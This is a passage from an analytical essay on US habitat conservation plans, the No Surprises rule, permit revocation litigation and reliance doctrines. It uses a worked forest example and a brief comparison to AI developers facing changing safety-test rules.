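Because so much depends on which events a plan anticipates, the handbook asks applicants to list the possible hazards and set a threshold for each, based on its size, frequency, duration or intensity. For events below the threshold, the plan should describe a response where one is needed, estimate its cost and identify assured funding. Events above the threshold count as unforeseen. The handbook's checklist includes disease, drought, fire, invasive species, sea level rise and economic downturns. It also includes volcanic eruptions, although in 1998 the Services used an eruption as their example of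 an unforeseeable event.

The handbook suggests treating a 100-year flood as a changed circumstance and a 500-year flood as an unforeseen one. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year permit is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. For a 500-year flood, with an annual chance of 0.2%, it is about 6%. The threshold therefore determines how the landowner and the public share the flood risk.

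Climate change can alter that division after the parties have signed. The handbook notes that, in some places, what used to be a 500-year flood may now happen much more often. If it became as frequent as the old 100-year flood, the chance of one during the permit would rise from 6% to 26%, but it would still count as unforeseen under a plan with a fixed threshold. The handbook tells planners to look at projected trends as well as past records. It also advises against using the average number of past fires as a threshold, because the actual number may be higher about half the time.

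The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Enhancement of Survival and Incidental Take Permits* (2024) kept the three cases almost word for word. It added the effects of climate change to the examples of changed circumstances, and it requires new plans to set out their responses to such circumstances in an adaptive management plan. It also clarified that a holder renewing a permit must meet the law in force at that time, based on the best data then available, but an amendment reopens only the part of the plan that the holder wants to change. A permit's length therefore determines how long the government may have to wait to renegotiate the whole agreement.

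### A 30-year forest plan

Suppose a company owns 100,000 acres of forest that contain 60% of the range of a rare bird (all figures are invented). Under its plan, the company sets aside 20,000 acres for the bird and may log the other 80,000. It spends $500,000 a year on conservation, with $300,000 going to predator control and $200,000 to captive breeding. The plan also provides for fires of up to 5,000 acres in the set-aside forest. After such a fire, the company must replant at a cost of $1,000 an acre, and it keeps $5 million in reserve for this. The plan does not mention disease.

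In year 6, a fire burns 3,000 acres of the set-aside forest. The plan provides for this changed circumstance, so the company replants and pays $3 million from its reserve. If the fire had burned 8,000 acres, replanting would have cost $8 million, but the Services could not have made the company pay more than the agreed $5 million. The government or a volunteer would have had to pay the other $3 million, or part of the forest would have gone without replanting.

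In year 14, a disease new to the forest begins to kill the birds. Vaccinating them would cost $400,000 a year. If biologists knew the disease was spreading towards the area when the parties signed the plan, it is a changed circumstance that the plan should have included but did not. The company then owes nothing for vaccination, although it may agree to help, and the Services may vaccinate the birds at their own expense.

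If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the disease, and it substantially worsens the bird's status, the Services may be able to show unforeseen circumstances. They could then require the company to move some of its $500,000 from predator control to vaccination, but not to spend $900,000.

In year 22, the population halves within two seasons for a reason nobody had predicted. The Services have to document the collapse and weigh the six factors. They have a good case, because the plan covers most of the bird's range. Research now shows that captive breeding produces far more surviving birds per dollar than predator control, so the Services have the company spend $400,000 on breeding and $100,000 on predator control. They can also change how the company manages the 20,000 acres already set aside.

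But biologists conclude that the bird also needs another 10,000 acres, which would cost $20 million to buy. Without the company's consent, the Services cannot take this land from the 80,000 acres open to logging. They can buy land, exchange federal land for it, or look for habitat elsewhere. If they fail, the company may keep logging unless the danger to the species becomes serious enough for the Services to revoke its permit.

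### Who pays when the plan is not enough?

The Services received more than 800 comments on the proposed rule, many of them about cases like the missing $20 million. Under the rule, the main responsibility for measures beyond the plan falls on the federal government, other government agencies, or landowners who do not yet have a plan. High Country News' *Critics say 'no surprises' means no protection* objected that taxpayers would have to pay for changes even when the government discovered that a deal was harming the species.

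Many commenters wanted the Services to identify funding that did not depend on annual appropriations from Congress. They pointed out that the Services could not guarantee the money because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from committing funds that Congress has not appropriated. The Services replied that only Congress could create such a fund. They added that they could help a species in other ways that did not always need new appropriations, such as moving animals, restoring habitat on federal land and exchanging land. They also expected unforeseen circumstances to be rare. In their view, having no guaranteed money for a failed plan was no different from having no guaranteed money to enforce the Endangered Species Act in general.

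That last comparison is weak because a landowner without a permit still breaks the law by harming the species, even when the Services lack the money to enforce the Act, while a permit holder may lawfully continue until the Services find the money. The promise is therefore close to the unfunded reimbursement in the earlier worked example, which had the same effect as a freeze. The promise is somewhat better than a freeze because the Services can rearrange the existing programme and use land they already control.

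The expectation that surprises would be rare is also doubtful. Commenters argued that long permits covering large areas and many species made unforeseen events more likely. The flood figures support this argument. If a plan faces ten independent hazards, and each has a 6% chance of exceeding its threshold during the permit, the chance that at least one will is about 45%. Some of these events would not seriously harm a covered species, so fewer would meet the rule's definition of a surprise. The Services responded by insisting that plans address all reasonably foreseeable events. That should reduce surprises, but if the planners overlook something, the Services have even less power to respond.

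Many commenters also objected that the rule gave certainty to landowners but not to species. The Services answered that thousands of acres of habitat were disappearing each year and that landowners had sought only a handful of plans since 1982. They argued that a promise that brought owners into the system would give species more protection than they were getting. The testimony *HCPs Are Legal Requirements, Not Voluntary "Deals"* countered that a landowner who wants to kill or harm protected animals needs a plan to do so lawfully, so the government should not treat the plan as a favour that it must repay. The Services' argument is stronger if owners without a plan would have destroyed habitat anyway, and weaker if they would have obeyed the ban on harming protected animals or accepted a plan without the promise.

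Other commenters asked for a clause that would let any interested party reopen a permit if its holder broke the terms, if the government listed a species that the permit did not cover, or if monitoring showed that the plan was not working. The Services replied that they could already suspend or revoke a permit for non-compliance, and that a holder would need an amendment to add a species. They offered no comparable way to reopen a plan whose holder complied but whose conservation measures were failing, and relied instead on whatever adaptive management the plan already contained. They also declined to require extensive monitoring as a condition of the assurances, because some plans had only minor effects.

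### Why the Services dropped the permit shield

The 1997 proposal would also have included a "permit shield". A holder who complied with the permit would have counted as complying with the Act's rules on take, even if circumstances, policy or regulations later changed. Only a statutory change or a court order that specifically required it could have altered the assurances.

Supporters argued that without a shield, a landowner who kept every promise might still be prosecuted. Opponents replied that the shield would stop the government and private citizens, who can sue under the Act, from enforcing the law. The Services denied that it would restrict citizens' lawsuits, but removed the shield from the final rule after reviewing *Shell Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1991 appeals court decision that upheld a similar shield for hazardous waste permits.

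Those permits lasted at most ten years, and the Environmental Protection Agency could modify or end them if new information justified different terms. Most incidental take permits lasted much longer, and the Services promised not to ask for more if unforeseen circumstances arose. They feared that the decision might not support a shield for such permits. The long terms and firm limits that landowners valued in No Surprises therefore made the shield harder to defend in court.

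The Services kept a policy of not enforcing the ban on take against permit holders who fully complied with their permits. They also said they could not identify a situation in which such a holder would be breaking the law. Landowners therefore had a statement of how the agencies intended to enforce the law, which gave them less legal protection than the binding commitment in the proposal would have.

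## Can a government take back a regulatory promise?

Environmental groups, a Native American tribe and several individuals sued over the No Surprises rule in July 1998, five months after the Services adopted it. The government won the case nine years later, but for about six months in 2004, a federal judge barred the Services from giving the promise to new permit holders. No court had found the promise itself unlawful. The judge imposed the ban because the Fish and Wildlife Service had made a procedural mistake in adopting a different rule, on when it could revoke a permit.

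### The Permit Revocation Rule

Opponents' first lawsuit, settled in March 1997, had already made the Services seek public comment on the policy. According to *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Norton*, a 2003 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a tally in the agencies' files showed 755 commenters against the proposal and 38 in favour of it as drafted. The Services adopted it anyway. The law allows this because an agency has to consider comments but does not have to follow the majority.

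The 1998 lawsuit therefore attacked the substance of the rule. The plaintiffs argued that the Endangered Species Act did not allow the Services to give up the power to change a plan when a species needed more protection. Regulations from 1985 had required permit holders to agree to change their plans if that became necessary to conserve the species.

On 17 June 1999, four weeks before the court was due to hear arguments, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued the Permit Revocation Rule. Until then, it could revoke any wildlife permit if a population declined so far that continuing the permitted activity would be "detrimental to maintenance or recovery of the affected population". The new rule removed that ground for incidental take permits. If the holder complied and the law stayed the same, the agency could now revoke such a permit only if continuing the activity would appreciably reduce the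 species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild and the problem had not been remedied.

Suppose a bird lives in five separate forests, and logging under a permit is wiping it out in one of them. The agency could revoke the permit under the old test, but not under the new one if the other four populations were enough to keep the species' prospects roughly the same.

The new rule also let the government's lawyers argue in court that the No Surprises promise would not doom a species, because the agency could still revoke a permit as a last resort.

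### Why the court suspended the promise

In December 2003, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that the agency should have put the revocation rule through notice and comment. An agency can skip that procedure if it only explains what existing law means, and the government argued that the rule merely clarified an existing power. The court disagreed because the rule narrowed the agency's discretion, required it to look for a remedy before revoking a permit, and gave permit holders a new right.

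The government also argued that a 1997 notice about technical changes to the permit regulations had given the public enough warning, but nothing in that notice suggested that the government would remove an existing ground for revocation. It added that it had invited comments in February 2000, eight months after issuing the rule. The court replied that an agency is less likely to listen once it has committed to a final rule, and that this agency had not shown it kept an open mind.

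The court struck down the revocation rule and told the Services to reconsider the No Surprises rule along with it. It did not decide whether the No Surprises rule was lawful. The government had relied on the revocation rule to defend the No Surprises rule, so it "cannot have it both ways" by asking the court to judge the No Surprises rule alone. On 10 June 2004, the court gave the agency six months to finish and barred new permits with No Surprises assurances in the meantime, but it left the assurances in existing permits in place.

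It was reasonable to connect the two rules. A promise the agency can cancel when one population declines is worth less to a landowner, and is less dangerous for the species, than one it can cancel only when the whole species is in danger. But under the order, landowners who finished negotiating a plan that summer had to wait for the promise because of a procedural mistake they had no part in.

Older permits also left landowners with the risk that the government had no power to make the assurances it gave. If a court later found the assurances unlawful, clauses in the permit would have kept it valid. The landowner could then have gone on logging or building, but the Services could have asked for more land or money.

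The promise's popularity with landowners also helped its opponents establish their right to sue. They had to show that the rule injured them, and the government argued that they should wait and challenge a particular permit. But the government had described the promise as a "carrot" that led many more landowners to apply for permits. The court accepted that more permits meant more lawful harm to animals that the opponents studied and watched.

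### When could the agency revoke a permit?

The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed the same revocation rule again in May 2004, received about 250 comments, most of them supportive, and issued the final version on 10 December. It made only one change, deleting a requirement that any remedy come "in a timely fashion". The agency explained in *Endangered Species Act Incidental Take Permit Revocation Regulations* (2004) that a remedy would probably take between a few days and a few months, but that cases differed too much for a fixed deadline.

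Under this rule and the general permit regulations it refers to, the agency could revoke an incidental take permit in five situations:

1. The holder wilfully broke the permit's conditions or the laws governing the permitted activity.
2. The agency suspended the permit, and the holder did not correct the problem within 60 days.
3. The holder became legally disqualified from having a permit, for example through certain wildlife convictions.
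4. The statute or regulation authorising the permit changed in a way that prohibited the permit from continuing.
5. Continuing the activity would appreciably reduce the species' likelihood of survival and recovery in the wild, and the problem had not been remedied.

The fourth situation shows that the promise in the No Surprises rule bound the Services but not Congress, which could still end a permit by changing the law.

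Only the fifth applied to a permit holder who had complied fully with a law that had not changed. Before using it, the agency had to try the remedies the No Surprises rule allowed for unforeseen circumstances. If they all failed, it would revoke the permit. By late September 2004, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had issued 737 incidental take permits and revoked none.

The agency therefore could not make a complying landowner pay slightly more, but it could cancel the whole permit. In the earlier forest example, the bird needed another 10,000 acres, which would cost $20 million. Suppose the company's remaining logging is worth $100 million, and the company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing its permit if it refuses to help. It should then be willing to contribute up to $10 million, or up to $1 million if it thinks the chance is 1%. The agency had never carried out this threat, so it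 probably did not persuade many landowners to volunteer much.

It was also unclear whether the agency ever had to revoke a permit. Some commenters wanted the rule to require revocation when a species was in jeopardy. The agency refused because these decisions depend on the facts and need discretion. Yet in the same document it accepted that it "must amend or revoke the permit" once it found the permitted activity likely to cause jeopardy. Landowners had a reason to emphasise the first statement, and environmental groups the second.

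### The appeal and the 2007 decision

The Services had meanwhile appealed the deadline and the halt to new assurances. They did not dispute that the agency had made the first revocation rule improperly. By the time the appeals court ruled in May 2005, the new rule was in force and the Services were giving assurances again. The court therefore dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the orders (Ginsburg 2005, *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Norton*). It did not decide whether a judge may suspend one rule because an agency made a related rule improperly.

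The case then returned to the trial court, which upheld both rules in *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Kempthorne* (Sullivan, 2007). The plaintiffs mainly argued that a conservation plan must help a species recover, because the Act defines "conservation" as bringing a species to the point where it no longer needs the Act's protection. They said the agency should therefore revoke a permit that prevents recovery.

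Sullivan found that the Act's specific criteria for permits outweighed this general definition. The criteria require an applicant to limit harm rather than to help a species recover, and the taking must not appreciably reduce the likelihood of "survival and recovery". Sullivan read "and" to mean that a permit could make recovery less likely, as long as it did not also make survival less likely. It was then logical to use the same test for revoking a permit as for issuing one. The No Surprises rule did not make such permits unlawful by making them more durable.

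The plaintiffs also argued that the rules were arbitrary because they promised landowners stable terms while letting the Services cancel the permit. Sullivan answered that revocation was a last resort, so it reduced landowners' security only slightly. Applicants had a reason to leave out foreseeable hazards, but this did not trouble the court because the Services could refuse such plans. The court also accepted that landowners needed an incentive, because prosecutions for unlawful take were difficult and rare. Only eight prosecutions for habitat destruction succeeded nationwide between 1988 and 1993.

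The court was judging the rules in general, so it presumed that the Services would check each permit for jeopardy before issuing it. Opponents could still challenge a particular permit.

Sullivan's reading of "and" is open to dispute. He acknowledged that two other trial courts had said permits must help species recover, but thought they had not examined the text closely. His decision also relied partly on deference to the agency's reading of the Act, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Another judge could agree with Sullivan without deferring to the agency, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

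### Paying for a broken promise

A government can keep the power to change the law and still promise to pay for the consequences. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Winstar*. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators lacked the money to pay off depositors at all the failing institutions, so they encouraged healthier institutions to take over the failing ones. The buyers took on debts larger than the assets they received. In return, the regulators agreed to let them count the difference toward their capital requirements as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and write it off over decades.

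In 1989, Congress sharply restricted this treatment. Three institutions that had made such agreements fell short of the new capital requirements, and regulators seized two of them. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The lead opinion, by Justice David Souter, read the contracts as promises to bear the cost if the rules changed, so they did not limit Congress's power to change the rules.

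This is close to the reimbursement promise in the earlier worked example. The US government generally pays court judgments against it from a permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund, so the winner does not have to wait for Congress to vote on the payment. Getting the judgment can still take a long time. Glendale Federal Bank, the only one of the three institutions that regulators did not seize, sued in 1990 and in 2004 was still in court over its award of about $381 million.

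A habitat permit does not clearly give its holder the same right. Many landowners signed agreements with the Services to carry out their plans, but these agreements often state that neither side will owe damages for breaking them. A landowner with that clause might persuade a court to block an improper demand for more land, but could not expect compensation like Glendale's.

### When an agency changes its position

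People who have no contract must fall back on the agency's duty to consider their reliance before it changes course.

The Supreme Court set out the basic test in *FCC v. Fox* in 2009. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television and then decided to treat them as indecent. The Court held that an agency must show it knows it is changing policy and give good reasons for the new one. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better, but it must explain the change more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

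The government failed this kind of test in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). It had ended a programme that shielded from deportation people brought to the United States as children, without considering how they had planned their studies, jobs and families around it. The Supreme Court set the decision aside, but added that the department could have considered this reliance and still ended the programme. The ruling gave the people affected more time by requiring the government to reconsider its decision properly.

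The companies in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) were in a position closer to that of an AI developer. They had applied to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, using guidance from the Food and Drug Administration to prepare their applications. They said the agency had led them to believe that they would not need certain long and expensive studies, and had then rejected their applications for weak evidence. The Supreme Court found that the agency had not changed its position on the evidence, because its guidance had never committed it to accepting a particular kind of study. Applicants who spend money relying on vague guidance therefore have little protection if the agency then finds their evidence too weak.

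Governments face stricter limits on changing the law for past conduct. The Constitution forbids criminal punishment for conduct that was legal at the time. Courts also presume that a new statute does not attach new liabilities to past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so (*Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, 1994), and a federal agency needs express permission from Congress to make retroactive rules (*Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*, 1988). But a rule about future conduct is not retroactive just because it makes an earlier investment worthless. For example, a ban on using a machine from next year is not retroactive, even if a company bought the machine this year and loses its money.

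In EU law, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable, and it generally prevents them from taking effect before publication. The related principle of legitimate expectations protects someone to whom an authority has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that comply with the law. A business cannot normally expect a general policy to stay the same when the EU institutions have discretion to change it. In *Mulder* (1988), however, the Court of Justice sided with a Dutch farmer who had accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. When the period ended, the farmer received no quota under new production limits, because quotas were based on how much each farm had produced while this one was out of the market under the scheme. The Court held that the farmer could not have expected to be excluded for having joined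 the scheme.

### When the rule becomes looser

The 2026 repeal of the definition of "harm" raised the opposite problem, because the government wanted to require less. The Services left existing permits in force, so a landowner who had already signed a plan could have more obligations than a neighbour who had waited.

Suppose the company in the forest example had needed its permit only because logging damaged the bird's habitat. A neighbour could now log similar forest without a permit, while the company still owed $500,000 a year under its plan. If the company gave up the permit, it would not recover the money it had already spent, and some obligations might remain. The Services noted in the Federal Register that conservation duties attached to the land would continue to bind later owners. A plan that also covered other kinds of take would be harder to give up.

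The repeal also affected businesses that had relied on the old definition. They restored habitat and sold the resulting credits to developers who needed to compensate for damage elsewhere. Commenters estimated that about $483 million had been invested in species habitat this way, and that the proposal had already discouraged another $300 million. The Services acknowledged that demand for credits might fall. But they considered the old definition unlawful, described the income that depended on it as "regulatory rents", and gave the investors' reliance "no or diminished weight".

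Permit holders and credit sellers had both planned around the same definition. The permit holders had individual assurances, and the Services left their permits alone. But the credit sellers had only a general rule that created demand for their credits, and the Services could rescind it after answering the sellers' comments.

A later administration could use the same reasoning to withdraw the No Surprises promise. The Act's permit criteria do not mention such assurances, so it might conclude that Congress never authorised them and that landowners' reliance on them therefore deserves little weight. Sullivan's decision would be an argument against this, but the Services repealed the definition of harm even though the Supreme Court itself had upheld it.

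### A developer without a permit or contract

The hypothetical developer built its safety programme around California's SB 53 and paid for a biological weapons test that later proved too weak. If the legislature amends the statute to require a better test, the developer has no contract claim like the one in *Winstar*. American courts presume that a statute sets policy until the legislature changes it, rather than creating a contract with the companies that obey it. Publishing a safety framework because the law requires one does not overcome that presumption. The duty to consider reliance would not help the developer either, since it applies to agencies and not to legislatures.

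The developer would have better protection for what it had already done. A court would be reluctant to read the amendment as allowing fines for releasing a model that met the old standard. But the state could probably require the new test for any model the developer continued to offer, including that one, so the developer could lose much of the model's value even without being fined for its release.

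If a federal agency had set the test, it would have to explain the change and consider what developers had spent on the old test. These duties might win the developer a delay or a transition period, but they would be unlikely to stop an agency that had good evidence of danger and explained the change carefully. A developer whose evaluators had followed loosely worded guidance might find, as the e-cigarette companies did, that the agency had never taken a position it could be held to. If officials block releases without publishing any criteria, there may be no earlier position, but the developer could still argue that the officials lacked legal authority or good reasons.

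In the EU, the developer would need a precise assurance from an authority entitled to give it. A politician's statement that the rules will stay favourable to innovation would not be enough.

A specific guarantee in a statute can sometimes give a company stronger protection, even without a permit or contract. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed that the Environmental Protection Agency would keep confidential any trade secrets in the safety data that pesticide makers had to submit. Congress then weakened the guarantee. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing trade secrets submitted during those six years, but not for those submitted before or after. A similar guarantee could protect technical information that a frontier developer gives to a regulator, but it would not stop the regulator from using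 what it learned to demand a stricter test.

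## Did habitat conservation plans attract landowners, learn and protect species?

The Services approved about 20 habitat conservation plans in the first twelve years after Congress created the incidental take permit, and nearly 500 by the time of the December 2003 ruling on the No Surprises rule. The government had told the court that the promise was the "carrot" that brought landowners in. Even if that is right, the increase in plans does not show that the agencies learned from them or that the animals did better.

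### How much of the growth came from the promise?

| Date | Plans approved so far |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 14 |
| 1994 | about 20 |
| December 1997 | 225 |
| December 2003 | nearly 500 |
| 2021 | more than 700 |

The 1992 and 1997 figures come from Harding, Crone and colleagues (2001), in *The Scientific Foundations of Habitat Conservation Plans*, and the latest from Carter, Malcom and Harl (2021). The Services approved a plan every few months before the promise began in August 1994, and about five a month over the next three years. The usual explanation, given in Bartenstein's *The Historic and Present Use of Habitat Conservation Plans* (2014), is that landowners made little use of plans until the Clinton administration offered assurances about their future obligations.

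The timing fits, but other changes in the same years could also explain the increase in plans. The list of endangered species had been growing quickly, which gave more landowners a reason to apply. In 1995 the Supreme Court confirmed that destroying habitat could count as harming a species, which made it riskier to go without a permit. The Fish and Wildlife Service was also promoting plans with the Interior Secretary's active support, and Harding and colleagues attribute the increase to that campaign.

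Much of the early growth in habitat conservation plans came from one species, the golden-cheeked warbler, which nests in central Texas. Of the 195 plans approved before September 1997, 94 covered it. Most plans at that time dealt with a single species on less than 100 hectares. An owner building on a small plot is soon finished, and so has less to fear from new demands in year 20 than a timber company does. Many of these owners probably cared more about getting permission to build than about a long-term ceiling on cost.

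The choice of species is better evidence that landowners valued the promise. *Habitat conservation plans under the Endangered Species Act* (Harl, Madden and colleagues, 2025) found that about 65% of the 748 species covered by a sample of 629 plans were not on the federal list. Nobody needs a permit to harm an unlisted species, so a landowner who includes one is mainly seeking the assurance's protection against a future listing. The agencies also encouraged broad coverage because they thought it improved planning for whole ecosystems. Coverage sometimes went further than the science could support. *Species Coverage in Multispecies Habitat Conservation Plans* (Rahn, Doremus and Diffendorfer, 2006) found that, in 22 plans covering several species, nobody had confirmed the presence of 41% of the covered species.

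Growth later slowed to roughly one plan a month, although the promise stayed in force apart from the six-month suspension in 2004. Growth may have slowed partly because plans became larger, since one county-wide plan could replace dozens of small ones. The total number of plans is uncertain. Brunk, Chinnici and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the effectiveness of a forest Habitat Conservation Plan*, cite a federal figure from 2016 of more than 1,000 plans on more than 18.5 million hectares. Some of the difference between counts may come from counting permits instead of plans, since one plan can support several permits.

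The promise probably helped attract landowners, especially large ones with long projects, but nobody can say how many of the 700 plans would have existed without it. The 2026 change to the definition of "harm" may provide a better test, because habitat damage alone no longer requires a permit while the assurances are unchanged. In a 2025 statement on the proposal, Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, warned that it would remove a key incentive for making plans. If applications now fall sharply, that would suggest that landowners came mainly because of the ban, and that the promise worked only in combination with it.

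### What the early plans knew, and what they measured

A group of 110 researchers at eight universities began the most detailed review of the early plans in autumn 1997. They selected 43 of the 227 plans approved by that December, choosing them to represent the range of sizes, regions, species and years. For each plan they read the permit and the agency's biological opinion, searched the scientific literature on the species, and worked through 965 questions. The work took about 16,000 hours.

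Harding and colleagues, who analysed the results, found that the plans' writers had mostly used the science that existed. In 60% of the plans, they had included all the available information that the reviewers considered "starkly necessary". But there was often little to use. For 51% of the species, there was no information on long-term local population trends, and for 42%, the data and analysis were too limited to show clearly how the permitted harm would affect the population.

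The plans were better at describing a species' current status than at predicting what would happen to it. Reviewers rated 64% of the status assessments as sufficient or better, and 53% of the estimates of how many animals or how much habitat would be lost. The share fell to 46% for the measures meant to offset the harm, 40% for monitoring, and 35% for the analysis of how the loss would affect the species. About a quarter of the plans also left out available data on environmental variation, which includes natural disasters and disturbance. These events determine whether a permit holder must do anything more under the No Surprises rule.

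Weak predictions would matter less if good monitoring could correct them. Harding and colleagues found that plans with poorly supported estimates of harm also tended to have weak programmes for measuring it, the opposite of what they had expected. Two plans for the Utah prairie dog relied on moving the animals elsewhere, although an earlier study had found that 95% of relocated prairie dogs died. Without careful follow-up, such a plan could fail even if its holder complied with every term.

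These ratings were judgements of documents by academics, many of them graduate students, though the groups compared their judgements on a common set of questions and found no strong differences. A landowner could reasonably object that a plan for one small building site does not justify years of fieldwork, but 94 such plans for the same warbler could together do serious damage that monitoring under any single plan would miss. Harding and colleagues suggested coordinating the monitoring across plans and testing different protective measures in different places, which would have been active adaptive management at little cost to each landowner.

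### How many plans could adjust?

Few early plans had a working procedure for changing course. *Lessons from Area-wide, Multi-agency Habitat Conservation Plans in California* (Camacho, Taylor and Kelly, 2015) cites Wilhere's 2002 study, which found that very few habitat plans included adaptive management or even contingency planning. The Fish and Wildlife Service's bulletin article *The Changing Face of HCPs* (2000) acknowledged that many plans had some contingency planning but typically lacked the formal monitoring and feedback that good adaptive management needs.

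Contingency planning sets out a known response to a known event, such as replanting after a fire. It is no substitute for adaptive management, because a plan can list such responses thoroughly and still include no way of finding out that its main conservation measure is useless.

In the 1997 sample, 88% of the plans with adaptive management provisions had a clear monitoring programme, compared with fewer than 30% of the others, according to figures that Camacho and colleagues take from the project's main report. The provisions may have caused the better monitoring, or better-funded applicants may have included both.

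In 2000 the Services responded with guidance that called for biological goals, monitoring and wider use of adaptive management. They described an adaptive strategy as essential where gaps in the data would otherwise create a significant risk to a species, a description that many of the plans in the 1997 sample might have met. Because the review predates this guidance, it cannot show how well later plans were written, and some are clearly better. Washington State's forest plan includes what Washington DNR's *Monitoring and Reporting* calls validation monitoring, which tests whether the habitat created under the plan benefits the animals. A State of Hawaii report covering eight active plans up to June 2025 compares permitted deaths with observed deaths and adds a statistical allowance for unobserved deaths at wind farms.

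### What the agencies did after approval

A clause that allows adjustment helps only if somebody reads the monitoring reports and acts on them. *Can Regulation Evolve?* (Camacho 2007) drew on scientific studies, interviews, surveys of agency officials, newspaper investigations and unpublished databases, and concluded that plans were seldom adequately monitored and even more rarely changed in response to new information. The agencies and the applicant typically negotiated most of a plan before other interested people were involved, so the agencies often missed information that outside scientists or local groups could have supplied.

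The 1997 sample gives some support to this last point. Only 11 of the 43 plans had a scientific advisory board, and those 11 were less likely to contain a section that reviewers rated inadequate. The statistical evidence is weak, though, and plans do not always follow their board's advice. The board for the Balcones Canyonlands plan in Texas recommended a reserve of 52,610 hectares, but the final plan aimed to protect 14,164.

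Staff time was one constraint. In a survey that Camacho and colleagues cite, almost 75% of Fish and Wildlife Service staff said they lacked the time or resources to monitor whether the plans they supervised were being carried out. Most of the effort went into getting plans approved. Applicants waiting to build press the agency for permits harder than anyone presses it to review a plan years after approval.

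*Can Regulation Evolve?* also criticized the Services more broadly for not collecting the results of habitat planning, which supporters had praised as an experiment in regulation. The Services had no systematic way to compare plans and find out which measures worked, so each negotiation benefited little from the hundreds before it. The No Surprises promise did not prevent them from using old plans to write better new ones, even if no permit holder had ever accepted a change to an existing plan.

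The promise reduced the incentive to learn within a plan, because a holder has little to gain from reporting a new problem and the agency may have to find the money to solve it. But the promise was not the only obstacle to learning. Monitoring was poor even where it could have shown that a holder was breaking the terms, in which case the promise would not have protected the holder. Ruhl (2005), in *Regulation by Adaptive Management*, places much of the blame on the institutions of administrative law, which were designed for decisions that agencies make once and then defend.

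### Did the government ever pay?

Camacho and colleagues asked people who had worked on plans how often the federal government had stepped in after a surprise, as it is expected to under the No Surprises rule. The interviewees, and participants in a 2014 meeting of agency staff, lawyers, developers and conservationists, called such cases "incredibly rare". This testimony comes from experienced people, but it is not a count, so it does not show that the government never paid.

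It could mean that surprises were rare, as the Services had predicted in 1998. But most plans had weak monitoring, so the government would have found few surprises even if they were common. It could also mean that there was no money. One conservationist told the researchers that federal spending per species had not grown in twenty years. If money was lacking, the promise worked much like the unfunded reimbursement in the earlier example.

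### Money, size and time in the large Californian plans

California has some of the country's most ambitious plans, covering whole counties and dozens of species. A state programme that began in 1991 had 23 active planning areas by 2015, on more than 11 million acres. State law requires all of these plans to include adaptive management, which shows that landowners and local governments will accept such a requirement, at least where a permit to develop is worth a lot to them.

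The plan for western Riverside County shows how good monitoring can guide conservation. It covers 146 species, and 15 to 25 people collect data for it, depending on the season. They discovered that the Quino checkerspot butterfly was moving to higher ground. University researchers then modelled where it was likely to go, so that managers could work out which land and corridors to protect. The plan area was large and varied enough to include the higher ground, whereas a smaller plan might have covered only land that the butterfly was leaving.

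Funding the plans was difficult. The Riverside plan depended partly on fees from developers, and the recession that began in 2008 reduced both building and fees. The cost of the land it still had to buy doubled over the life of the plan. Camacho and colleagues found that funding for early plans more generally focused on buying habitat, with less attention to the cost of monitoring and managing it afterward. Participants recommended raising as much money as possible at the start, before land prices rise and contributors drop out.

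Monitoring can also mislead when it measures too little. A 1986 plan for the Coachella Valley fringe-toed lizard required an annual survey of the lizards but not of the conditions that made their numbers rise and fall. The population declined between 1988 and 1990, and the Services presumed the conservation measures were inadequate. In fact, a two-year drought had caused the decline, and by 1992 the population had reached its highest level on record. If the plan had included a trigger based only on the number of lizards, the trigger might have forced an expensive change to measures that were working.

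At San Bruno Mountain, the model for the 1982 law, nobody monitored the habitat. Camacho and colleagues think this may explain why the plan failed to restore the native grassland or deal with the exotic plants that legislators had expected it to remove.

Plans that cover a large area give animals room to move, but they can be hard to complete and can force planners to simplify until the plan no longer fits the places it covers. Planners for renewable energy in the Californian desert tried to cover 22.5 million acres in a single plan. The draft ran to more than 8,000 pages and drew over 12,000 comments, and in 2015 the authorities postponed the part for non-federal land. An independent science panel had already objected that the planners put desert shrubland and coastal chaparral in the same category and proposed to manage them identically.

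Permits have lasted from a few months to 100 years, and those for large plans typically last 30 to 50. Supporters of long permits argue that a big plan is too expensive to prepare for a short term, and that it takes decades to buy land and restore a population. But the 1997 review found that plans with shorter permits had better estimates of the harm they would cause. A longer permit also leaves more time for the original analysis to become outdated while the assurances still apply.

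One proposal is to give longer or stronger assurances to plans that do more for a species. Camacho and colleagues report that this has been hard to negotiate because applicants insist on assurances for the whole term. Another is to require a bond large enough to cover the worst case and return it in stages as the permit holder shows that the damage was smaller. The bond would back the promise with money, but it would also raise the cost of joining and might keep some landowners out.

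### A risk that planners could foresee but did not specify

Climate change is hard to classify as either a changed or an unforeseen circumstance. By the 2000s everyone involved could have known that the climate was warming, but the effects on a particular valley or bird by 2040 were much harder to predict. Many planners therefore said little or nothing about it. Camacho and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Melinda Taylor and Holly Doremus, which found that only 11 of 32 plans mentioned or addressed climate change. Some newer plans mentioned it as a reason for adaptive management, but according to a 2012 study by Paola Bernazzani and colleagues, they did not connect particular climate scenarios to particular actions.

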